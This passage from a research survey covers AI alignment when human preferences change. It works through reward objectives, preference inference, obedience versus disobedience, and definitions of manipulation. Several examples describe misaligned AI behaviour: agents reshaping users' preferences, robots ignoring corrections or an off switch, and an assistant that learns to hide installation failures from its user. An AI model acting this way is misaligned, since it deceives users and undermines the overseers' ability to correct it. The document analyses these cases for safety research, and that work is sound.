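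They also describe lock-in in a cooking game, where a player and a robot score 25 points for each finished dish. The player also gets $\theta$ points for delivering an onion and $1 - \theta$ for delivering a plate. Doing a task makes the player like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1 and each plate halves it. Suppose the player starts out liking only plates ($\theta = 0$). Delivering one onion would raise $\theta$ to one half, and the player might then spend more time on onions, which the initial reward function does not reward. A robot that maximizes the initial function therefore has a reason to keep the player from delivering an onion, even when the delivery would raise the score. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has a reason to keep the player from the plates instead, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions can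 earn more.

An agent scored by the person's initial reward function can also move the person away from that function. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The best policy under Derek's initial reward function is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him indefinitely, but every step of this life scores −10 under the function he then holds. One can construct similar examples in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

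A current-reward agent that ignores coming changes gets a different result because it replans at each step. It encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops when he is unhappy. In this example, his ambition then returns, so the agent starts encouraging him again.

An assistant that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone. This is the more comfortable answer, as the initial reward function's answer was for natural Bob, but it is less clear whether it is the right one. Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, and an assistant that never helps him has denied him his greatest ambition. Carroll and colleagues mark inaction as the desirable policy here, but say that readers may object to such judgements.

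### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a run. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the sums are over steps 0 to $H-1$. In every row but the last, the agent maximises the expected value of the formula. The last row instead sets conditions on the policy.

| Objective | Formula | Appeal | Example that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
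| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Conspiracy: influences Bob at any horizon above two |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge better in hindsight | Conspiracy: influences Bob even at a horizon of one |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Later changes to the reward cannot raise the score | Poet: makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$ | People may develop as they would have without the agent | Poet: Derek would have kept his ambition, so the agent acts on it |
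| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Rules out all influence | Personal trainer: can never nudge Diana |
| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$, separately at each step | The agent cannot plan to change later rewards | Clickbait: the user ends up disillusioned |
| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Uses the correct judge, if there is one | Poet: still makes Derek miserable if his ambitious self is the judge |
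| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | $EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for all $\theta$, and no other policy that passes this test is better for one $\theta$ and at least as good for the rest | No self is worse off than without the agent | Personal trainer: only inaction passes |

The natural-shifts objective closely resembles a counterfactual reward whose default policy is to do nothing. It prevents the agent from choosing the preferences it is judged by, but satisfying those preferences may still change the person for the worse.

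The privileged objective is only as good as the chosen judge. One candidate is an idealised version of the person, who knows more, thinks faster and is free of bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is a proposal of this type, and Roderick Firth gave a similar account of moral judgement in 1952. Nobody can ask such a person for feedback, because no one can reach that state; Firth's ideal observer, for example, would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues accept that a person may have one true reward function, but they expect any function we learn in practice to differ from it, and so the learned function will at least appear to change.

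The examples are thought experiments with numbers chosen to make a point. They prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't show how often each would fail with real people or that any other objective must also fail.

### Approximate matches with real training methods

Carroll and colleagues also link these objectives to existing methods, but warn that the links are only approximate. Training a recommender by reinforcement learning on clicks resembles optimising real-time reward, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. Learning a reward model and then optimising it for a long time resembles optimising initial reward.

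The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback fits two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each word fragment the model produces is a step, the training resembles final reward, since the rater judges the response after reading all of it. If each full response is a step, the same training resembles myopic reward.

The matches also assume that the system can tell which cognitive state a person is in, that everyone changes in the same way, and that training covers every starting point. Without these assumptions, the learned reward mixes the rewards of different people in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues expect such a mixture to behave like a badly chosen privileged reward. Raters often judge conversations they took no part in, so an agent trained on their ratings has a direct incentive to influence the raters, and any effect on users is less direct.

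### Requiring every self to agree

Unlike the other objectives, ParetoUD neither chooses a judge nor bans influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either, or leave Taylor undecided. The scores below are invented to fit their description.

| Judged by | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
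|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor, as a cook | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Taylor, as a teacher | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The designer first lists every reward function Taylor could reach, which gives the three rows. Next, the designer compares each policy with inaction and discards any that scores lower in even one row. Both careers meet this requirement, called unambiguous desirability. Finally, the designer discards any remaining policy if another scores at least as high in every row and higher in at least one. A dull job that scored 1 in each row would pass the comparison with inaction but be discarded at this step. Neither career beats the other in this way, so the agent may encourage either.

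The method never compares one row with another. If the teacher's scores were all a hundred times larger, the result would be the same. It therefore avoids the problem with the direct learner, whose choice of career depended on the units of its reward functions.

For Bob, the same procedure permits only inaction. Suppose the agent shows him conspiracy theories on $n$ of $H$ steps. By natural Bob's reward function, the total is

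$$10(H - n) - 100n = 10H - 110n$$

Inaction scores $10H$, so a single act of influence disqualifies a policy. Even a small chance of one does, because it lowers the expected score. Tired Diana rules out a single nudge in the same way, no matter how grateful she would be afterwards. Whenever one reachable reward function ranks inaction strictly above every other policy, no other policy can pass.

The word "reachable" makes the test stricter than it looks. Suppose a tutor could make a pupil hate mathematics by humiliating him. The version of the pupil who hates mathematics is then one of the judges. If he scores having lessons below having none, the test rules out teaching at all, even if the tutor would never humiliate anyone.

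Requiring agreement between a person's original and changed preferences can also permit a change that looks bad. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He drinks one unit a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His score then falls to −5 because he is worried and still short of his target. ParetoUD permits this because two units is exactly right by the original Charlie's standard and better than one by the anxious Charlie's standard, under which his anxiety lowers the score of both alternatives equally. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy as hard to assess.

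The original Charlie might well object to becoming an anxious person, but a DR-MDP cannot represent this objection, because its reward functions can score only what happens in the world, not a change from one reward function to another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for research on such "preference-change preferences". Carroll and colleagues suggest that a future version of the model should let people express them directly.

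The test also needs a meaningful inaction policy, but a recommender always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary posts as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They add that if nothing a system can do would be acceptable to all of a person's selves, its designers should ask whether to build it.

### Which self has authority

One response is that most changes of preference are learning. A person who stops going to a restaurant after two bad meals wanted good food all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this for cases where people find out what they like, because an AI system can then aim at the stable preference behind the changing ones. But preferences also change through drift, choice or transformation, and the new ones may be no better informed than the old. When they aren't, a rule of following the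 better-informed self doesn't determine which preferences the system should follow.

When a person's answers change, it can be hard to tell from the data whether the later answers better reflect what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined people's moral judgements over several sessions. In two groups, the models fitted to people's answers became less uncertain over time and used fewer features of each scenario. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers. Or they may have stopped considering all the information, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide.

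One argument for favouring the present self comes from what Parfit called the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on the aims one has now, without giving special weight to aims one will have later. Carroll and colleagues regard this as broadly equivalent to the initial-reward objective. Parfit also rejected judging a whole life from no particular moment, because people always evaluate their lives from some point within them. A designer who wants an agent to be fair to all of a person's selves is looking for the sort of timeless judgement that Parfit thought unavailable in practice.

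The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that all the selves should count. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks whether we should decide by our present values, our past ones, our future ones or some combination. He developed his answer after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. In a 2021 essay for the website Open for Debate, he describes a person as a collective of selves, with the present self making decisions on behalf of the rest. It owes something to future selves because they will live with the results, and to past selves if they made sacrifices from which it benefits. Pettigrew's rule for choosing an action $a$ is to maximise

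$$\sum_o P(o \mid a) \sum_i w_i\, U_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is how likely the person now thinks outcome $o$ is, $U_i(o)$ is its value to self $i$, and $w_i$ is that self's weight.

We can apply this to Bob by counting both his selves at every step, with weight $w$ for natural Bob and $1 - w$ for the conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing is then worth $110w - 100$ per step and influencing him is worth $100 - 200w$, so influence is better whenever $w$ is below 20/31, or about 0.65. With equal weights, the agent should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Diana's numbers are the same, so anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana has to weight their selves differently, for a reason that has to come from outside the formula.

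Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes this objection with a case from the book. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now but knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. His theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so he argues separately that it is reasonable to favour selves who are psychologically close to the present one, an idea he takes from Parfit. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same argument, she should choose the portraits, although one could reasonably think that her later values are better and deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory allows that weighting too, and Burri concludes that the theory gives limited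 practical guidance. She also doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

Pettigrew's rule requires people to know how their future selves will value things. The philosopher L. A. Paul says they cannot always know this. Transformative experiences, such as having a first child, change what people value in ways they could not have foreseen. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) argues that we cannot accurately imagine such an experience beforehand, so we have no value to assign to it when we decide.

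In an exchange published as *Transformative experiences* (2015), a critic replied that parenthood is not so unknowable. Someone with two children has a good idea of what a third would be like, and many childless people have helped to raise younger siblings, nieces or nephews. Paul agreed that the case is less clear for later children and limited her claim to the first. The critic worried that each such restriction makes the argument lose some of its apparent universality. *Experience Transformation and Imagination* argues instead that transformative experience, in a generic sense, is everywhere. If so, people regularly make such choices without the foresight Paul thinks they need.

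Paul's argument weakens the authority of the earlier self in particular. ParetoUD lets tired Diana reject a life with more energy, but if she cannot imagine that life, her score for it is a guess. An assistant might know more about it than she does. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the reward functions a person could come to have by studying other people who are already in the relevant cognitive states. This assumes that people in the same cognitive state share a reward function, which is doubtful for something as personal as parenthood. Even with an accurate prediction of what she will value, Diana would still have to decide whether that should count now. Carroll and colleagues stress that the ambiguity remains when everyone's reward functions are fully known.

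They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends, pupils and children who are changing, even though the helpers have no theory of which self matters. They suggest that designers aim for behaviour that people find acceptable, since there may be no optimal behaviour here.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, develop this into a different goal for AI systems. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and that people form them partly through interaction, including being asked about them. In their view, designers should regulate how a system influences the development of people's preferences, instead of satisfying the preferences people have at some moment. They want the resulting values to be coherent, well grounded in fact, protected from manipulation, and endorsed on reflection by the people who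 hold them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites this proposal alongside DR-MDPs as part of a move away from fixed targets.

This approach sets conditions on how a person may change instead of searching for the right reward function, but it still leaves open whose judgment should have authority. After being influenced, Bob might endorse his conspiracy theories on reflection. A designer who requires reflective endorsement must still decide which version of Bob should do the reflecting, and which earlier influences on him were legitimate.

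## If the model of the person is wrong: inference or correction

A direct learner treats a correction as evidence about a fixed intended reward, and may carry on as before if it thinks the evidence is weak. A current-reward agent that ignores future changes to its reward function acts on whatever reward function the correction puts in place. The direct learner does better when the correction is a mistake and its model of the person is good, but if the model is bad, it may ignore a correction that was right.

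### How many corrections it takes

Suppose an agent is choosing a career for its user. With the rewards that Armstrong and colleagues gave the child, it chooses medicine only when the probability it assigns to $R_B$ is below 1/11. It starts 99% sure of $R_B$, but the user keeps telling it "doctor".

Let $q$ be the probability, according to the agent's model, that the user is right on any one occasion. If the agent treats the corrections as independent, each one divides the odds in favour of $R_B$ by $q/(1-q)$. The odds start at 99 to 1 and have to fall below 1 to 10, so the agent changes its choice after $n$ corrections if

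$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^n > 99 \times 10 = 990$$

| How often the agent thinks the user is right | Belief in $R_B$ after three corrections | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97% | 18 |
| 80% | 61% | 5 |
| 95% | 1.4% | 3 |

A current-reward agent changes after one correction, whether or not the correction is sound. If the two careers were worth the same, the direct learner would still need 12 corrections at 60% and two at 95%.

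The direct learner can be justified in resisting correction. If the initial 99% is well founded and the user really is right 60% of the time, a first "doctor" is correct in only 1.5% of cases. Even from a user who is right 95% of the time, it is correct in only 16%. But the 99% also came from the agent's model, and it may be wrong too. If the user is right 95% of the time and the agent assumes 60%, the agent needs 15 more corrections than it should before it yields.

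The assumption that corrections are independent matters just as much. A user who says "doctor" 18 times may be repeating one opinion, and an agent that models the corrections this way learns nothing after the first. Its belief in $R_B$ stays at 98.5% if it assumes 60% reliability, or 84% if it assumes 95%, so it won't choose medicine however often the user repeats the correction.

Everitt and colleagues describe the general problem. A direct learner ignores an update it judges uninformative, which is harmless if the update is wrong. But it can misjudge whether an update is informative if its likelihood, the rule that connects what people say to what they want, is misspecified.

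### Three explanations of the same behaviour

The agent might try to learn $q$ from the user's behaviour instead of assuming it. But a user who should become a doctor and is right 95% of the time says "doctor" 95% of the time, and so does a user who should become a banker and is right 5% of the time. If the agent initially considers these two levels of reliability equally likely, and likewise for every other such pair, the corrections will never move its belief in $R_B$ from 99%.

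Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. At least three pairs fit any policy, including that of a user who always says "doctor":

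| Planner | Reward function | What "doctor" means |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for everything else | The user wants to say it |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for everything else | The user wants anything but this, and always picks the worst option |
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The user wants nothing in particular |

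Every reward function fits the policy if we choose the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that an agent with no further information can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations of the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces any pair that fits can also produce the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are almost as simple as any pair that fits can be. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, one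 for the planner and one for the reward function, so what the person really wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture based on examples and on the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The point about minus signs doesn't depend on it. Both arguments assume a programming language in which these basic operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation.

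### What could settle the matter

People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few simple ones will be enough. In the career example, the assumption that users are right more often than not excludes the 5% reading and breaks the tie.

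The Boltzmann model makes a stronger assumption of this kind, that people's mistakes are random and worse mistakes are rarer. This assumption rules out the anti-rational reading, but it causes the agent to misinterpret people who make the same mistake repeatedly. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Others start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjust it to fit the person's behaviour.

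Another possibility is to look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites, but calling is rational for either one. If we could read her decision procedure, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if we know what each part of the procedure represents, and we don't have those labels for the human brain.

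We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume, for example, that she wants the same thing in both hands. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes gives unstable answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument, and others in which the order of the questions affected how they described their values.

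An agent that infers what people want needs an assumption about how they make mistakes. An agent that always accepts the latest correction avoids this inference, but its builder assumes that the latest correction is the one to follow.

### When disobedience serves the person better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers what its owner wants. In each round, the owner orders an action and the robot decides what to do. The inferring robot remembers all her earlier orders, so it can recognise some of her mistakes. If its model of her is correct and it acts on the average of the reward functions it considers possible, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot. The two do equally well only if she always gives the best order, so that the inferring robot never has reason to disobey.

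The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, although it also takes longer to learn from her. Armstrong and Mindermann see a troubling implication in this argument, which is that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots a wrong model. The true reward was a weighted sum of ten features of each action, and the robots had to learn the weights. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models also included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

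To see why missing features lead to disobedience, suppose a robot models its owner as caring only about speed. She orders the middle of three speeds because the fastest is too noisy. Under that model, the fastest setting is best if she likes speed, and the slowest is best if she dislikes it. No weight on speed makes the middle setting best, so the robot never obeys this order, however often she repeats it.

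Misjudging how often she makes mistakes matters less if the robot ignores its prior beliefs and picks the reward function that makes her orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot acts the same way whatever noise level it assumes, provided her mistakes follow the Boltzmann model. In the career example, such an agent would choose medicine after one correction at both 60% and 95%. The direct learner needs 18 corrections at 60% because it starts so sure of banking.

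This robot also almost always obeys the first order it receives, which gives it a way to test its model. Milli and colleagues had it obey for ten rounds and check how often an order, taken alone, would have led it to choose the action the person ordered. If this happened too rarely, the robot assumed that its model lacked something and went on obeying. In simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

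### A sign error and an ignored off switch

In the off-switch game, a robot lets a person switch it off because her decision is evidence about the value of its plan. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove this reason. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer gets a sign wrong, so the robot values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$.

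The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes this action whatever the human says. If $\theta = 1$, which happens together with the fault in 5% of cases, the result is −50. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other cases, the average is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-50) = -1.05$$

Now suppose the human can tell the robot to shut down before it does any harm, and shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot ignores her because it calculates that continuing is worth at least 2. It is uncertain about $\theta$, as it should be under the theory of assistance games, but it gives no weight to the possibility that its reward formula is wrong.

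If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action first. A working robot complies and earns 1. A faulty one starts the risky action, and she shuts it down, which earns 0. The average is then 0.9.

This solution fails if the robot can avoid the place where she can shut it down. A faulty robot knows about the hard-coded command, so it may take another route. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down when it should be doing its job. The designers could instead compensate the robot for exactly what it expects to lose, so that it is indifferent to shutdown. The robot would then avoid the switch for even a slight gain, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else, but could be shut down if avoiding the switch left it even slightly worse off.

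Milli and colleagues' test might catch this particular error, because under the faulty formula no value of $\theta$ justifies an order to take the safe action. Carey objects more generally that a system guarding against some errors in its model can still resist correction when the model has others, and that no feasible computation can cover every way a model might be wrong. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified piece of code than on the accuracy of the robot's entire model of people.

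The two papers are mathematically consistent. Milli and colleagues' guarantee requires the robot to have correct beliefs, and Carey's faulty robot does not have them. His numbers are hypothetical and show only that the failure is possible.

### Options the person never considered

An agent that learns from choices also has to know what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper, larger packet sits nearby in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

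Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava. They varied whether the person's real options included the best route, and how the robot's list of options differed from the real one. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot with the right list. Each row averages 24 cases with randomly chosen lists.

| Best route among the person's options? | Robot's list compared with the real one | Mean regret |
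|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shorter | 0.04 |
| Yes | Longer | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Longer | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other. If the person would choose the same route from either list, the swap also turns a harmful error into a helpful one.

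The last row contains the worst cases. In one, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the robot thought the person could take was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted to walk far and through as much lava as possible. This is the anti-rational reading again, but here the person made no mistake and the robot was wrong only about which routes were available.

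Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of long lists, which make the case in the last row less likely. However, a long list misleads the robot about the peanuts, because the shopper noticed only one packet. They also suggest that a robot should fall back on safe behaviour if somebody chooses something that is not on its list.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

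People can also give bad corrections because they did not see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can suppress the error message. When the log shows nothing, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

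Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. A user who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure values the outcome at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The user therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. The user would rate the visible failure higher only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

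In general, a user who sees observations $o$ rates them by the return they expect,

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

where $s$ is a possible course of events, $G(s)$ is its true return and $B(s \mid o)$ is the user's belief that it happened. Standard training treats the ratings as if they measured $G$ directly, so it rewards behaviour that looks good. Lang and colleagues prove that, if this leads to a worse policy than the best one, the policy has at least one of two faults. It may make people overestimate its results more than they would under the best policy, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real reward so that people underestimate it less, which they call overjustification. A doctoral student does the second by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same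 to the user.

Obedience would not fix this, because a current-reward agent would follow the mistaken ratings too. An agent that knew what the user believed could interpret the ratings better. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases, giving the learner the beliefs of a simulated user. Standard training failed in all four, while the learner given the beliefs found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not settle which policy was best.

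Even a perfect model of the user can leave the reward undetermined. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the user thinks both are equally likely, and they are really worth 5 with hiding and 6 without, the ratings reveal only the average of 5.5. Values of 100 and −89 have the same average, and an agent that learned those would be eager to hide errors. In general, the learner cannot distinguish $G$ from

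$$G + G' + c, \qquad \text{where } \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \text{ for every } o$$

The constant $c$ is harmless because it doesn't affect which policy is best, but $G'$ can do harm if some reward function could produce it. If the only such $G'$ is zero, small errors in the model of the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Otherwise, the designer needs feedback from people who can see more. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing in some expensive ratings based on full observation, or letting people question the agent about what they missed.

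### Inference that people can replace

A direct learner can also use the compromise that Everitt and colleagues suggest for the counterfactual agent. The agent infers the intended reward but plans as if its learning process will never change, so people can adjust the inference or turn the agent into a current-reward agent.

Suppose the career agent has ignored three corrections and assumes that its user is right 60% of the time. An engineer raises the assumed rate to 95%. The agent has no reason to prevent this, and when it recalculates from the same three corrections, it chooses medicine.

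This design also removes one of the problems in Carey's example. His robot avoids the switch because it takes the hard-coded command into account when it plans. An agent that ignores future changes to its learning process has no such reason to avoid the switch, even if its reward formula contains a sign error, because its indifference comes from how it plans rather than from what it believes about people. The design still requires correct planning code, and presumably also the assumptions behind the other indifferent agents, that the learning process affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward does not depend on the process itself. Everitt and colleagues present the idea briefly and don't analyse its incentives separately.

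An indifferent agent does not protect people's ability to change it. It would dismantle the equipment that engineers use to update it if doing so saved a step, as Carey's compensated robot did for a trivial gain. It may also do something irreversible before people change it. And it would accept a change from anyone with access, including a thief.

The designer must also decide which messages count as evidence and which change the learning process. If a message like the user's "doctor" could change the process, the agent would again obey every correction. If only an engineer can change it, a user whose corrections have no effect must first convince the engineer that the agent, not the user, is wrong. Once the engineer switches the inference off, the agent will follow mistaken corrections as readily as sound ones.

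All of this depends on someone noticing that the inference is wrong. The user with the empty log thinks the assistant is doing well, so they would see no need to replace anything.

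## Which influence on people counts as manipulation

A user who rates a hidden failure as a success is wrong about a fact, and would see the mistake in a fuller log. It is harder to say whether anything has gone wrong when an assistant changes what its user wants. One response is to forbid all such changes, and some researchers have proposed treating any intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it harms anyone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that this definition would include a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, since the program is useful only because it changes what the pupil believes. Therapy and honest medical advice would also count as manipulation. But a designer who permits some kinds of influence has to specify which ones.

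### What the decision problem leaves out

The agent that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and the one that could nudge Diana off the couch face the same decision problem, with the same scores. Carroll and colleagues used this pair in their 2024 paper on changing rewards to argue that no rule that takes only the decision problem as input can both protect Bob and have the agent nudge Diana.

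A test that separates the two cases therefore needs information that this decision problem doesn't contain. It might use what the person knows about the agent's methods, whether they asked for the change, or whether their new beliefs are true. Two familiar tests use only the decision problem and the agent's objective, so they give the same result for Bob and Diana. Under one, influence is suspect if the agent's objective gives it a reason to change the person. Under the other, influence is suspect if the person develops differently than they would have under a default policy.

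### A smoker and an assistant

Suppose a smoker talks to an assistant every evening, and after two months no longer wants to smoke. The designers reward the assistant for each smoke-free day. It could have achieved this in several ways:

- **Open advice.** The smoker asked for help with quitting. The assistant gives accurate reasons and practical suggestions, and drops the subject when told to.
- **Hidden steering.** The smoker asked only for help with cooking. The assistant slips in remarks that make smoking seem shameful and never mentions its aim.
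- **Nagging.** The assistant announces that it wants the smoker to quit, then raises the matter every evening despite requests to stop.

In a causal influence diagram, a path runs from the assistant's messages to the smoker's desire for cigarettes, then to the number smoked, then to the reward. The assistant may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the desire in all three versions. If the designers instead rewarded the accuracy of each message, as judged by a doctor who never learns what the smoker does, that path would disappear. The result of the test would then change, even though the assistant might give exactly the same open advice.

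The incentive test is more useful for preventing manipulation than for defining it. Designers can check whether a system has an incentive to manipulate people before anyone uses it. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and that a system can manipulate people without one. For example, a language model may imitate the manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

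The comparison with a default has a different weakness. If the smoker would otherwise have kept smoking, all three versions count as influence, and so would talking a non-smoker into smoking. Lying to the smoker every evening would not count if the lies had no effect. The result also depends on the choice of default, which for a recommender could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform. If the smoker would otherwise have seen a doctor whose advice worked equally well, open advice no longer counts as influence.

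### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include and the difficulties with each, but they don't offer a finished definition. The first feature is an incentive to change people, discussed above.

The second is intent. They count a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative message sent once during random exploration. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious or relieve designers of responsibility. One possible check is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. If shame stops working on the smoker and the assistant switches to fear, it is probably planning around the smoker's reactions. There is no agreement, however,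 on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. It is hard to measure because people may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

The last feature is harm. On one account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Hidden steering that improves a smoker's health then looks harmless. But one can argue that bypassing someone's judgement harms them even if the result is good. The same dispute arises over organ donation, where registering people unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, partly because opting out takes effort.

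Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. Open advice is therefore persuasion, but nagging fits neither category. A smoker who is nagged to quit hasn't agreed to the nagging but can still smoke, so it isn't coercion in the usual sense, which their paper describes as leaving someone only one acceptable choice.

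Ashton and Franklin would be more willing to call nagging manipulation. They hold that manipulation depends on whether someone deliberately changes a person's preferences without permission, so people can be manipulated even when they are aware of it and understand how it works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses how the EU's law should define manipulative techniques, takes a middle position. It treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

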